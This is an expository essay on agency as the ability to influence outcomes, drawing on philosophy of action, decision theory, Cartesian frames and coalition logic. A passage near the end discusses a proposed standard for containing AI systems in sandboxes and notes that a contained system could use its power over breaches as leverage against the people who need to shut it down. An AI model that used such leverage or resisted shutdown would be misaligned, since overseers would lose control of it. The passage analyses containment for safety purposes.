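# Agency as the ability to influence outcomes, and whether the parts of a hierarchy have agency of their own

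## The definition and the question it raises about parts

Agency is the capacity to act, and an agent is anything that has this capacity. Writers in philosophy, sociology, biology and computer science disagree about what the capacity consists of. Some define it by its effects, so that a system has agency to the extent that it can make a difference to what happens. In *The Constitution of Society* (1984), the sociologist Anthony Giddens argues that all action depends on being able to "make a difference" to a course of events, and that a person who loses this ability altogether stops being an agent. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (Chan, Salganik and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar definition for colloquial use, in which agency is the ability to take actions or affect outcomes.

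The definition is easy to apply to a person alone in a room. It is harder to apply when systems contain other systems, because several of them can influence the same outcome. For example, when a company delivers a parcel, both the company and the employee who carries it to the door influence whether it arrives.

### Why define agency by its effects

Much modern philosophy of action starts with intention rather than influence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Agency*, the word in its usual narrow sense means performing intentional actions, and the standard theory explains these by the desires, beliefs and intentions that cause them. The theory suits adult humans, but to apply it to a bacterium or a limited company, one must first show that such a thing has beliefs. The philosopher Donald Davidson, whose work underlies the theory, thought that only creatures with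 language have beliefs.

Defining agency by its effects avoids that argument, because we don't need to know anything about a person's mind to find out whether they made the grass greener by turning on a sprinkler. The example comes from *Agency from a causal perspective*, in which MacDermott, Fox and colleagues count bacteria, people, football teams, governments and some computer programs as agents, though they treat influence on the world as only one of several ingredients of agency.

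The definition also does not need a theory of consciousness. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, describe a corporation as wanting to maximise shareholder value, whether or not it has any experiences, and they describe AI systems the same way when their behaviour is sufficiently goal-directed. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, call this kind of agency functional, as opposed to phenomenal. But someone who thinks that agency matters because agents feel and care about things will object that the definition describes something else.

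Agency on this view also comes in degrees. A thermostat can only control a heater's output, while most people can choose among a great many movements and words. The degree depends partly on things outside the system. A language model has little influence while only its developers use it, as MacDermott and colleagues point out, but a great deal once millions of people can reach it. In a short definition on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI, a rock lacks agency for internal reasons, and a child who isn't allowed to choose anything lacks it for external ones. So an agent may lose agency without changing at all, as a delivery driver does when the truck is in the repair shop.

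"Make a difference" is too broad a definition of agency. Ferrero (2022) observes in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* that the sun makes a difference to the skin it burns, and vinegar to the milk it curdles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Action* opens with the contrast that a fire is active when it burns a log, but ants building a nest act in a sense in which the fire does not. Many writers therefore add that the difference must serve a goal. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, define agency as the capacity to steer outcomes toward a goal, and argue that whether a system has agency depends on a frame that the observer chooses.

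*Influence* is the dependence of an outcome on what a system does, whether or not the system has a goal. *Control* is influence that a system uses, or could use, to bring about a selected outcome. Giddens gives an example that shows influence without control. Someone flicks a switch to light a room, and the light alerts a prowler, who runs into a policeman and spends a year in gaol. The person had influence over the year in gaol because it depended on the flick of the switch, but it also depended on too many other things for the person to have had any control over it. Giddens declines to call it something the person did.

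### A delivery company

Chin and colleagues illustrate their account with a delivery company, its drivers, their trucks, and the trucks' brakes. Adding a dispatcher gives the example enough levels to show most of the difficulties.

The company sets delivery targets, such as 95% of parcels arriving the day after posting. A dispatcher sorts the day's parcels into routes and gives one to each driver. The driver chooses how fast to drive, which lane to use, and where to stop when a van is blocking the loading bay. The truck's brakes regulate wheel speed. A sensor measures how fast each wheel is turning, and a controller eases the brake pressure when a wheel is about to lock. The company, dispatcher, driver, and brakes are each a *unit*, which here means anything at one level of a hierarchy, whether or not it is an agent.

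An *outcome* is a way the world may turn out, described at a chosen level of detail. "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" is one outcome, and "the parcel arrives on Tuesday at 10.40 with a dented corner" is a more detailed one. A *goal* is an outcome, or a set of outcomes, that a system works towards. A system's *environment* is everything outside it that it interacts with. A system's *policy* is the rule that determines what it does in each situation it can observe. The rule need not be written down; if a driver always slows near schools, that is part of the driver's policy. Environment and policy are terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains programs by trial and reward, but they apply equally to a driver.

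Finally, a *probability distribution* gives each possible outcome a number that expresses how likely it is, and the numbers add up to one. The idea is useful because a unit can seldom fully determine an outcome. A driver who leaves the depot at six instead of eight might raise the chance of a punctual delivery from 70 to 95 per cent. The parcel may still be late, but the driver has made a difference by changing the distribution.

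| Unit | Goal it works towards | What it can vary | Some of its environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Punctual delivery at low cost | Targets, pay, size of the fleet | Customers, rivals, fuel prices |
| Dispatcher | Meeting the company's targets | Who gets which stops, and in what order | Drivers, trucks, the day's parcels |
| Driver | Finishing the route on schedule | Speed, lane, parking, breaks | Traffic, the truck, the dispatcher |
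| Brakes | Slowing the wheels without locking them | Brake pressure | Wheels, road surface, the driver's foot |

The right-hand column shows that "environment" is a relative term. The driver and the dispatcher are each part of the other's environment, and the driver is also part of the brakes' environment, as a source of pressure on a pedal.

All four pass the plain test for agency, since the parcel might have come late, or never, if any one of them had worked differently. Few people would be content to conclude that all four have agency. The driver seems a clear case, being a person who could have taken another road, but somebody else set the stops, their order and the timetable. The dispatcher shapes forty journeys a day but moves no parcel, and affects deliveries only through drivers, who may misread the route or ignore it. The company has the largest effects of all, but it acts only through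 its employees and machines. On ice, the speed of the wheels may depend more on the brakes than on the driver's foot, but most people would still call the brakes just a mechanism.

More detailed criteria do not remove the disagreement. Chan and colleagues, who consider only software and machines, list four characteristics that tend to increase a system's agency: underspecification (the degree to which it can reach a goal without instructions on how to do so), directness of impact (the degree to which it affects the world with no human in between), goal-directedness and long-term planning. Routing software that replaced the dispatcher would rate high on underspecification but low on directness, since a human driver would still control the vehicle. An automatic braking system would rate low on underspecification and high on directness. Miehling and colleagues deny agency to a thermostat because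 its rule for heating stays the same even if heating starts to have different effects. Brakes with a fixed rule would presumably lack agency for the same reason. Chin and colleagues treat both the company and the driver as things that can set goals, and the brakes as a subsystem whose goal the driver neither chose nor designed.

### Three relations that share the name "hierarchy"

"Higher" can refer to several relations, so a company may not be higher than a driver in the same sense that the driver is higher than the brakes. *Hierarchy (glossary)*, in the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge (SEBoK), has separate entries for levels of authority, the grouping of elements into wholes, the containment of one system by others, and an abstract view of a system. In *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962), Herbert Simon remarked that "hierarchy" had generally meant a chain of authority, with a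 boss and subordinate subsystems. He widened it to cover any system made of subsystems that are themselves made of smaller ones, down to some level that the investigator treats as elementary. For a biologist, that level might be the cell or the protein molecule, depending on the research.

A driver is part of the firm, and brakes are part of a truck. This *part-to-whole* relation involves no authority, since a truck has none over its brakes.

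*Command* is the relation between the dispatcher and the driver. The driver is not part of the dispatcher, but both are parts of the firm. Membership and command can each exist without the other. A self-employed driver can take the dispatcher's orders for a day without joining the firm, while the firm's accountant belongs to it and never hears from the dispatcher. Command works through messages, which take time and can get lost. Drivers can also influence the dispatcher. Giddens argues that all dependence gives subordinates some means of influencing their superiors, and a dispatcher with forty routes and forty drivers will soon learn which routes the drivers refuse.

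*Levels of description*, which are harder to keep in mind, are coarser and finer ways of describing the same events. Suppose the firm has a policy of making a second attempt when nobody is home. On a given day, that policy consists of particular drivers ringing particular doorbells, leaving and coming back. An observer can describe these events coarsely, as what the firm does, or finely, as what each driver does. A memo telling drivers to try twice, by contrast, is a link in the chain of command. Abel and colleagues connect the study of agency to two well-known schemes for distinguishing levels of description. David Marr, who studied vision, distinguished the computation a system performs from the algorithm it uses and the hardware that runs it. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished explanations by physics, by design, and by beliefs and desires.

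The differences matter when someone says that a higher level controls a lower one. If the levels are the dispatcher and the driver, this is ordinary cause and effect between two people. If they are the company and the driver, it may be shorthand for what the dispatcher does, or it may be the much stronger claim that the company as a whole does something further. If they are a policy and the acts that realise it, the claim is puzzling, because it is unclear how a policy could control the events it consists of. The same ambiguity arises in biological theories of agency. *Agency as Internal Control* (2024) describes a "field theory" on which goal-directed behaviour occurs when entities at higher levels of nesting influence entities at lower ones. The higher entities are fields in space, external to the things they direct, so the influence passes from one thing to another. The theory therefore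 does not support the idea that a policy acts on the acts that make it up.

### The whole and the part

The delivery company raises two questions about agency, both of which Ferrero lists among the field's open problems. One is whether groups and institutions have genuine agency, and the other is whether components such as a heart or a single cell do. The three relations bear on these questions differently.

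One question is whether the company has any agency beyond that of the people and machines in it. The hierarchy here is one of parts, wholes and levels of description, and nobody need be in command. One argument against separate agency is that the company would make no deliveries without the contributions of its employees and machines. An argument for it is that the company can keep the same targets for thirty years while its entire staff changes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it as unresolved whether the agency of groups in general reduces to that of individuals or is a kind of its own. The same question arises for systems of AI agents, where Miehling and colleagues hold that agency can emerge in the whole from interactions among much simpler agents, people and their environment.

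An effect that no part intended is weak evidence for or against agency. Giddens describes a chessboard scattered with two kinds of coin. Each coin moves until at least half of its neighbours are of its own kind, and the board ends up sharply segregated, although the rule doesn't require anything so extreme. When households behave like this, the segregation may last for decades. It results from what they all do together, but neither the households nor the city seems to have aimed at it.

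The other question is whether the driver has agency when the driver's goal comes from above. The same question applies to the brakes, whose goal came from engineers who may never have heard of the firm. The dispatcher *delegates* to the driver, which means giving a lower unit a goal and leaving it some choice of means. Economists who study delegation call the person who receives the goal the agent and the person who gives it the principal. Chan and colleagues borrow that usage for algorithmic systems, with humans as the principals. Others use a stricter standard that separates an agent that sets goals from a system that only serves them. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (2024), for example, requires that agents be able to develop new goals while pursuing the ones they started with.

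Whether a whole is an agent does not settle whether its parts are. A crowd leaving a stadium consists entirely of agents, but few people would call the crowd an agent. A firm might reasonably be considered an agent even if its staff followed a rulebook line by line and had almost nothing to decide at work. *Decomposing agency* allows that an agent may have separable components, and that none, some or all of them may reasonably be regarded as agents themselves.

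For people who build AI systems, this range is a set of design options. In the systems that Miehling and colleagues describe, a person supplies a task, and several agents, each a language model with access to software tools, divide it up and delegate pieces to one another. Drivers hired by a firm arrive with habits, loyalties and a view of the job, whereas the designer of such a system has to decide which components receive a goal and how much choice they have in how to pursue it.

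## Philosophical accounts of agency as control

If the ability to influence outcomes is enough for agency, then sunlight and vinegar are agents. Many philosophers would narrow the definition to control, but they disagree about what control is. Some think it depends on what causes a movement, others on what the agent can do about the movement while it is happening, and others on whether the agent had the power to do nothing. They developed these theories for people and animals, not for companies or devices such as brakes.

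### Reasons as causes

The standard theory of action goes back to papers that Davidson collected in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), the first from 1963. For Davidson, a reason combines a favourable attitude towards some kind of action with a belief that the action at hand is of that kind. The attitude need not be sensible, and one of his examples is a lifelong urge to drink paint.

Davidson argues that the reason must also cause the action, because people can have a reason for doing something but do it for a different one. Suppose a driver wants to save fuel and knows that slowing down will save it, but slows down only to look at an accident. Either reason would make sense of slowing down. On this theory, curiosity is the driver's actual reason because it caused the driver to slow down.

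Davidson used the example of the light switch and the prowler two decades before Giddens, but drew a different conclusion from it. He argued that flipping the switch, lighting the room and alerting the prowler are one action under several descriptions, and that the person need not have intended it under all of them. On his account, a person is the agent of an event if what they did was intentional under at least one description.

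He applies the test to spilled coffee. Someone who deliberately spills a cup of coffee has acted, and so has someone who deliberately spills it thinking it is tea, although only the first meant to spill coffee. Likewise, an officer who torpedoes the *Bismarck* thinking it is the *Tirpitz* is the agent of the sinking. But if somebody else jiggles the drinker's hand, the drinker has not acted, even if the stain is the same.

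Effects have only a secondary role in this theory. If someone poisons a grapefruit and the victim dies, the death makes it true that the poisoner killed someone, but the poisoner did nothing further after moving their hands. Davidson concludes that we never do more than move our bodies, and that "the rest is up to nature". Causation can extend a person's agency from a movement to its consequences, but it can't explain in the same way why the movement was the person's own. If that is right, no amount of information about a system's influence on the world will show that it is an agent.

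### The climber

Davidson at first hoped to state sufficient conditions for intentional action, but later gave up. His 1973 example of a climber shows the difficulty. The climber is holding another man on a rope, wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he never chose to let go.

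Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain. The deviation can also occur after the movement. In another well-known case, a gunman shoots at an enemy and misses, but the noise wakes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the enemy to death. Di Nucci argues in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that both cases trouble us because the person lacks control, the climber over his hands and the gunman over the pigs.

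Defenders of the causal theory have tried to specify the right kind of causing. Mele and Moser require the agent to follow a plan contained in the intention, so death by pigs does not count if the gunman planned to use a bullet. Di Nucci replies that one can always construct a new deviant case that fits the more detailed plan. If the plan was to hit the victim in the chest, the bullet might strike a bulletproof vest and knock the victim onto a knife. Even a complete plan would not help, because an invisible superhero might catch the bullet and steer it along the path the gunman had in mind.

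Schlosser suggests instead that the desire and belief must cause the movement because of their content, meaning what they are about. Nervousness breaks this connection, since the climber's nerves might have had the same effect if he had wanted to let go a minute later, or with only one hand. Tännsjö (2009), in *On deviant causal chains*, objects that many of the small leg movements in kicking a ball do not respond to the content of the wish to kick it either. Schlosser could say that those movements are not intentional actions on their own, though Di Nucci thinks that the kicker, if asked, would admit to having meant them.

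Probably the best reply to the climber example is that a reason must keep shaping the movement until it is finished, not merely start it. Di Nucci takes this to concede that action requires control as well as the right causes. The concession seems compatible with a causal theory, since a causal theorist can agree that agents must control their movements and add that they control them to match an intention.

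### Guidance

In *The problem of action* (1988, first published in 1978), Frankfurt rejects the causal theory. He accepts that actions have causes, but denies that any particular kind of causal history makes them actions. In his view, a movement is an action if the person guides it while it occurs. The climber's loosening grip is not an action because he can no longer correct it.

Frankfurt begins with a broader category, purposive behaviour. Behaviour is purposive if its course is subject to adjustments that compensate for interference, and if whatever explains the interference does not also explain the adjustments. The brakes on the delivery truck meet both conditions. Ice explains why a wheel is about to lock, but we need the controller to explain why the brake pressure then falls. A stream that runs around a fallen rock fails the second condition, since the rock explains both the obstruction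 and the detour.

The adjustments don't have to happen for a movement to be guided. Frankfurt imagines a driver whose car is coasting downhill under gravity alone. The driver is content with its speed and direction and never intervenes, but is ready to and could do so more or less effectively. The car therefore moves under the driver's guidance.

Purposive behaviour inside a person is not always the person's action. The pupils widen for a purpose when the light fades, but a mechanism guides them, not the person. The causal theory excludes this case more simply, because no desire or belief makes the pupils widen. Frankfurt has to explain what makes some guidance the person's own without appealing to action, because he uses guidance to define action. Di Nucci avoids part of this circularity by treating guidance as a readiness to intervene, which is not itself something one does, but this leaves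 open whose readiness it is.

Buehler offers the most promising answer, drawing on psychological research into how animals direct their attention. A macaque hunting for raspberries moves its attention from one part of a bush to another until it finds some. A bright object that suddenly appears at the edge of its view can also draw its attention, but the macaque does not guide that shift. If psychologists can identify how the two processes differ, Frankfurt's distinction no longer depends on a prior idea of action. The brakes raise the same question as the pupils, since they correct the wheels without guidance from the driver. Whether such a part could itself be an agent is a separate question, and some philosophers think it is a mistake to describe parts in terms that belong to the whole person.

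Frankfurt's theory applies easily to animals. A spider moves its own legs when it walks, but not when a boy has tied strings to them and pulls. *Mind and Reality*, a lecture course by Butterfill, sets out the argument Frankfurt builds on this example. The difference between acting and being moved is the same for spiders as for people. Spiders have no intentions and do not deliberate, so intention cannot explain the difference in spiders, and therefore cannot explain it in people.

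One might reply that spiders do have intentions. *Don't Spiders Have Intentions?*, another of Butterfill's lectures, mentions *Portia labiata*, a spider from the Philippines that stalks other spiders. It also quotes Buehler, who thinks that spiders very likely lack intentions made up of concepts, but that many animals without such intentions control their behaviour flexibly. Davidson could not give this reply, because he held that beliefs require language. A causal theorist would do better to deny that the difference is the same in both species. An older entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the purposeful activity of Frankfurt's spider as one level of action and intentional action as another. The causal theory would then cover only what creatures do for reasons, and a single definition for drivers, spiders and software would have to come from another theory.

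### The power to refrain

Some philosophers think that the widening of a person's pupils is not an action because people cannot choose whether it happens. Alvarez (2013), in *Agency and Two-way Powers*, holds that human agency requires a two-way power, which a person with the ability and the opportunity can either exercise or not. Cooking omelettes is a two-way power, because a cook with eggs, a pan and free hands may still decide not to make one. Hearing is a one-way power, because a person whose ears are working hears a sound whether or not they choose to. People can also do things unintentionally by exercising a two-way power. For example, someone who deliberately presses a button without knowing that it will start a war starts the war unintentionally.

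A two-way power can't be just a pair of one-way powers, one to act and one to refrain. One-way powers operate whenever their conditions hold, so a person with both would act and refrain at the same time if the conditions for each held.

In *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, Steward (2020) describes agency as the power to settle matters that were still open. On this view, someone who stands up could have stayed seated even if everything up to that moment had been the same. Steward concludes that earlier events cannot have made the action inevitable. Alvarez allows that people may have two-way powers even if earlier events determine everything that happens in the physical world.

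Kim Frost has argued that the notion of a two-way power is incoherent. If acting and refraining are forms of a single thing, then the power is a one-way power to do that thing, and if they are not, there are two powers. Steward answers that the "two ways" are courses that events may take when somebody has the chance to, say, sing. They are not two ways of exercising the power to sing, because people exercise that power only by singing.

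Chance alone doesn't give something a two-way power. A radium atom may or may not emit a particle at noon, and if the decay is truly random, nothing about the atom explains why it happens then rather than later. Steward once thought that radium therefore had a two-way power, but she now argues that it has no power to emit at noon in particular. She thinks many animals do have two-way powers, possibly including Frankfurt's spider. Alvarez writes only about people.

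The climber seems an easy case, since he couldn't help letting go. But Alvarez also says that people who sign a confession under torture choose to sign, because our only measure of whether a person can resist is whether they do. By that standard, it is less clear that nervousness left the climber no choice. Alvarez could answer that the prisoner knowingly signs, whereas the climber's grip loosens like a reflex, and she attributes reflexes to systems within the person.

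Buckareff, in *Two-Way Powers as Derivative Powers*, objects that theories of this kind can't explain how people's reasons account for what they do. If someone with the same reasons could equally have done nothing, the reasons seem to leave the action unexplained. A remark by Steward in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power* (2021) suggests a reply. A preference for Scotland over the Isle of Wight may determine where someone goes on holiday but not exactly how they move their hands on the steering wheel. The reasons explain the kind of action and leave the particular movements open. Steward admits, however, that freedom over minor details isn't what matters most.

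### A device that never intervenes

In 1969 Frankfurt also argued against the need for alternatives, describing cases in which someone seems responsible for an action although they could not have done otherwise. Steward discusses a version in which Black wants Jones to vote for Clinton. Jones always blushes before he considers voting for Bush, and if he blushed, Black would trigger a mechanism in Jones's brain to make him vote for Clinton. But Jones never blushes. He votes for Clinton for his own reasons, and Black never triggers the mechanism.

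The causal theory easily accounts for this, because Jones's reasons caused his vote and Black caused nothing. Frankfurt's own guidance theory has more difficulty. Di Nucci argues that it is incompatible with the 1969 cases. If Black took over, Jones would not be guiding his hand, so what followed would not be Jones's action, and it would be false that Jones was going to perform the action whatever happened. A defender of guidance can still say that Jones acts in the actual story because he can steady his hand or correct a slip of the pen, even though he can't change which candidate gets the vote.

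Steward defends two-way powers in a similar way. Had Black intervened, Jones's body would have made the movements of voting, but Jones would not have exercised his power to act. In the actual story he did exercise it, and he could have refrained. Steward compares two senses of "kill". Jones might kill someone by exercising a power he could have refrained from using, or he might kill only in the sense that an axe does, because Black is using his body as a tool.

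Critics such as Fischer think that this alternative is too slight to matter. Jones could not freely have voted for anyone else, and a takeover of his brain hardly seems a way for him to escape blame. Steward answers that they are judging whether blame is fair, when her question is whether anyone acted. Shabo challenges her more directly in *Agency without Avoidability*, which defends the possibility of unavoidable actions. The dispute depends on whether Black could make Jones act or could only make his body move. Alvarez argues that Black could only make his body move, because causing an event in someone's brain is not the same as causing them to choose. Anyone who rejects that premise will still think that the device refutes the theory.

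In a simpler example from John Locke, a man wakes in a room with someone he longs to talk to and stays, unaware that the door is locked. Alvarez locates the man's agency in his choice to stay, since he could have chosen to leave and tried the door. Described coarsely, the outcome is beyond both his influence and Jones's, because the man will be in the room and the vote will go to Clinton whatever either of them prefers. If agency is defined as influence, they have it only if the outcome is described in more detail, such as whether the man tries the door.

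### Storms and failed attempts

A storm can flatten a town in an afternoon, and few people can have so much influence in that time. But it has no reasons, can't hold back, and does nothing to get back on course if a hill turns it aside. It still counts as an agent on a broad everyday notion that Alvarez mentions, which includes anything that makes things happen. An article in The Philosophers' Magazine gives a reason to prefer a stricter notion. Oxygen and water have the power to rust iron, but they can't avoid using it, so they manifest the power without exerting it.

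In the opposite case, a person acts but achieves nothing they wanted. A driver who takes a parcel to the right address and finds the street flooded has still acted. One can still define agency by influence, because the driver usually succeeds. Alvarez similarly treats ability as roughly a matter of repeated success, so a golfer who misses a short putt may still have the ability to sink it.

McGinn, in *Action and Trying*, describes a more difficult case of failure, in which a paralysed patient tries to move an arm at a physiotherapist's request but the arm stays still. McGinn objects to Davidson that the body is itself part of nature and may not move as we intend, so perhaps all we ever do is try. Davidson already stretches "bodily movement" to cover mental acts such as deciding, and could perhaps extend it to trying. But then a person can act without influencing anything outside their own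 mind.

### Acts as propositions

Formal theories of decision begin with a list of things the agent can do. In *The Logic of Decision* (1965), the philosopher Richard Jeffrey defined an act as a proposition that the agent can make true at will. A proposition is a claim that is either true or false. "The driver leaves the depot at six" is an act if the driver is awake and has the keys, but "The parcel arrives on Tuesday" is not, because the driver can only make it more likely.

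Leonard Savage's earlier theory had kept acts, states of the world and consequences apart, and treated an act as a rule that assigns a consequence to each state. Jeffrey made all of them propositions, so that a single set of probabilities and values covers both what the agent does and what comes of it. The value of an act *A* is an average over its possible outcomes *O*, weighted by how likely each is if the agent performs the act:

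*V*(*A*) = Σ *P*(*O* | *A*) × *V*(*A* and *O*)

Suppose an on-time delivery has a value of 1 and a late one has a value of 0. Using the earlier probabilities, leaving at eight has a value of 0.70. If the driver leaves at six, the lost sleep reduces the value by 0.1, giving 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85, so the driver should leave at six.

The probabilities in this formula need not measure influence. If only careful drivers leave early, early departures will correlate with punctual deliveries even if departure time has no effect on punctuality. Jeffrey's definition also takes control for granted. To list the driver's acts, we must already know what the driver can bring about at will, which is what the philosophers above were trying to explain.

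Paralysis and lost keys are problems here too, because a person may be wrong about what they can do at will. One remedy is to count only tryings or decisions as acts. Another is to treat an option as a probability distribution over acts, such as a 98 per cent chance of leaving at six and a 2 per cent chance of oversleeping. Neither remedy settles the case of Jones. He can make it true at will that his vote goes to Clinton, and Jeffrey's definition does not require that he could also have made it false, so his vote going to Clinton appears to be one of his acts.

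## What a system can ensure or prevent

Jeffrey's definition of an act presupposes a list of things the agent can make true at will. The mathematical theory of Cartesian frames also starts from such a list and uses it to determine which outcomes the agent could force. Scott Garrabrant published the theory in 2020 as a series of posts on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) presented part of it to philosophers in *Cartesian Frames* and noted that it fits well with Jeffrey's definition.

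A Cartesian frame is a table in which each row is an option the agent has, each column is a possible state of the environment, and each cell is the outcome of that option in that state. Formally, a frame *C* over a set of outcomes *W* consists of a set of options *A*, a set of environment states *E*, and a rule that gives an outcome *a*·*e* in *W* for every option *a* and state *e*. The environment can include other people, so a column may represent someone else's choice.

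Abel and colleagues leave the choice of frame to an observer. A Cartesian frame makes two parts of that choice exact: where the agent ends and the environment begins, and how much detail the outcomes contain.

### Two keys

Suppose a missile launches only if two officers, Ruiz and Novak, both turn their keys. Ruiz's frame looks like this:

| Ruiz's options | Novak turns her key | Novak leaves her key alone |
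|---|---|---|
| Turn the key | Launch | No launch |
| Leave the key alone | No launch | No launch |

A set of outcomes *S* is *ensurable* if at least one row contains only outcomes in *S*. An agent that picks this row gets an outcome in *S* whatever the environment does. *S* is *preventable* if at least one row contains no outcomes in *S*, and *controllable* if it is both ensurable and preventable. In symbols:

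Ensure(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a*·*e* ∈ *S* for every *e* in *E*}

Prevent(*C*) = {*S* ⊆ *W* : for some *a* in *A*, *a*·*e* ∉ *S* for every *e* in *E*}

Ctrl(*C*) = Ensure(*C*) ∩ Prevent(*C*)

Ruiz cannot ensure a launch, because neither row contains only launches. He can prevent one by not turning his key. He therefore does not control whether the missile launches. By the same reasoning, neither does Novak.

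We can also treat the two officers as a single agent. This agent has four options, and since nobody else's choice matters, its frame has only one column:

| The pair's options | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Both turn their keys | Launch |
| Only Ruiz turns his key | No launch |
| Only Novak turns her key | No launch |
| Neither turns a key | No launch |

The pair can ensure a launch by choosing the top row and prevent one by choosing any other row. So the pair controls the launch, although neither officer does alone.

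This sense of "control" is much stricter than the everyday one, because only the worst case counts. A delivery driver who leaves at six has a 95 per cent chance of arriving on time but cannot ensure it, since a flood might close the road. In the strict sense, the driver therefore has no control over punctuality. One remedy is to delete the column for the flood and say that the driver controls punctuality if the roads are open. Deleting columns never reduces what an agent can control, and neither does adding rows. But somebody must decide which possibilities to ignore, and the theory has no rule for this. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities for later work, and measures of influence in bits are better suited to cases like the driver's.

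### Coalitions

Pauly (1999), in *Modeling Coalitional Power in Modal Logic*, borrowed a formal definition of ensuring an outcome from social choice theory, the study of collective decisions such as elections. A group of agents, or coalition, is *effective* for a set of outcomes if it can guarantee that the outcome will be in that set. An *effectivity function* lists, for each coalition, all the sets for which it is effective.

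Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, explains why a list of what each agent can bring about alone is not enough. If one agent can bring about one state and another a different state, the list doesn't determine what happens when both act at once. Pauly therefore makes the outcome depend on everyone's actions together, as in a game, but leaves out the players' preferences. A coalition *G* is effective for a set of outcomes *X* if its members have a joint plan that leads to an outcome in *X* whatever everyone else does. This is the same as ensuring *X* in a Cartesian frame whose rows are *G*'s joint plans and whose columns are everyone else's plans.

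Coalitions can combine their guarantees. If *G* and *H* have no members in common, *G* can ensure *X*, and *H* can ensure *Y*, then together they can ensure an outcome that is in both *X* and *Y*:

if *X* ∈ *E*(*G*) and *Y* ∈ *E*(*H*), then *X* ∩ *Y* ∈ *E*(*G* ∪ *H*)

Here *E*(*G*) is the collection of sets for which *G* is effective. The rule, called superadditivity, holds because each coalition can carry out its plan without the other's help. *Beyond Ability* (Wang 2026) uses it to show that a coalition never loses power by gaining members. The new members can at least ensure that some outcome occurs, and when this trivial guarantee is combined with what the original coalition could ensure, the larger coalition can still ensure everything the original could.

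Wang also distinguishes four positions a coalition can be in with respect to an outcome. It may be able to both ensure and prevent the outcome (full control), only ensure it, only prevent it, or do neither (full inability). Wang's example of full inability is Matching Pennies, a game in which two players each lay down a coin and the result depends on whether the coins match. Neither player alone can guarantee a match or a mismatch, but together they can guarantee either. The table compares this game with the two keys and with a bank where either of two clerks can call the police by pressing a button.

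| Situation | Outcome in question | What one person can do alone | What the pair can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | The missile launches | Prevent it | Ensure or prevent it |
| Two alarm buttons | The police get a call | Ensure it | Ensure or prevent it |
| Matching Pennies | The coins match | Neither | Ensure or prevent it |

Wang proposes full inability as a standard for containing AI systems, meaning that a system should be unable to force a breach of its sandbox and also unable to ensure that none happens. A system that cannot force a breach might still be able to ensure that none happens, and might use that power as leverage. The standard makes sense for events that other people need to be able to bring about, such as shutting the system down, but less sense for breaches. A perfect sandbox would fail the test, because no breach could happen and the system inside would trivially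 be able to ensure that none did.

A player in Matching Pennies who saw the other coin before choosing would have two extra options, "copy it" and "do the opposite", and could control whether the coins match. The theory of Cartesian frames defines observation in terms of such options. An agent can *observe* whether *S* holds if, for any two of its options, it also has an option that gives the same outcome as the first when *S* holds and as the second when it doesn't. So an agent can never both observe and control the same thing. If the two officers, acting as one agent, could observe whether the missile launches, they could choose to prevent a launch if there is one and ensure a launch if there isn't, which is a contradiction.

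### What joining forces requires

Superadditivity depends on the independence of agents, which *Ceteris Paribus Structure in Logics of Game Forms* (2013) describes as the assumption that agents can never lose choices because of other agents' choices. Hierarchies often seem to violate this assumption. If one van is left in the yard, either of two drivers can take it, but they can't both take it. A dispatcher who keeps the keys takes the choice away from both. We can restore independence by redescribing the option as *trying* to take the van, but then neither driver can ensure getting it. *A minimal coalition logic* (2024) instead drops the assumption, along with the assumptions that agents always have some action available and that everyone's actions together determine a single outcome.

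Members of a coalition must also be able to coordinate. Suppose two friends are cut off during a phone call. They can reconnect if one calls and the other waits, so as a pair they are effective for reconnecting. But if they have no convention about who calls, both may wait, or both may call and get a busy signal. *The Logic of Joint Ability in Two-Player Tacit Games* examines such situations, in which a coalition has a winning strategy but cannot use it because its members can't coordinate. An effectivity function describes what a coalition could do if its members all followed the right plan. It doesn't describe how they would settle on that plan, which in an organisation may take up most of the managers' time.

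We cannot always work out what a team can do by combining the frames of its members. Garrabrant defines an operation for this, called the tensor, but it can produce environments that nobody intended. If we apply it to Ruiz and Novak's separate frames, the team's frame has two columns instead of one. In one column, the missile launches if both officers turn their keys, and in the other it never launches. The second column appears because the officers' frames would look the same if someone else held a third key. A team that faces both columns cannot ensure a launch. Garrabrant therefore also defines a version of the tensor that lets us delete such spurious environments. But we cannot tell from the two frames whether to delete this one, because that depends on whether there really is a third key.

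### Seeing to it that something happens

Another family of logics describes what an agent is doing as well as what it could do. These logics originated in articles by Nuel Belnap, Michael Perloff and Ming Xu, and their central phrase is "sees to it that", usually shortened to "stit". In the simplest version, an agent sees to it that *X* if its present choice guarantees *X*.

This has an odd consequence for Locke's man, who stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. His choice to stay guarantees that he will be in the room, but so would any other choice. Belnap and Horty (1995), in *The deliberative stit*, studied a version that avoids this result with a further condition. An agent sees to it that *X* in their sense if

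1. every outcome that remains possible given the agent's choice is in *X*, and
2. some outcome that was possible before the choice is not in *X*.

The lecture notes *Deliberative stit, refraining, and group actions* (*Session 9* of a course on such logics) justify the second condition on the grounds that if *X* was bound to happen anyway, the circumstances made it happen and the agent had no real choice. On this definition, Locke's man sees to it that he leaves the door untried, but not that he is in the room. Similarly, Jones does not see to it that Clinton gets his vote, because Black's device would have produced the same vote if Jones had wavered.

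The second condition requires only that the outcome could have been different, even if changing it would have taken someone else's cooperation. It resembles the power to refrain, but it is weaker than control in the strict sense. If Ruiz leaves his key alone, he sees to it that there is no launch, because his choice guarantees this and a launch was possible, even though he could not have ensured a launch.

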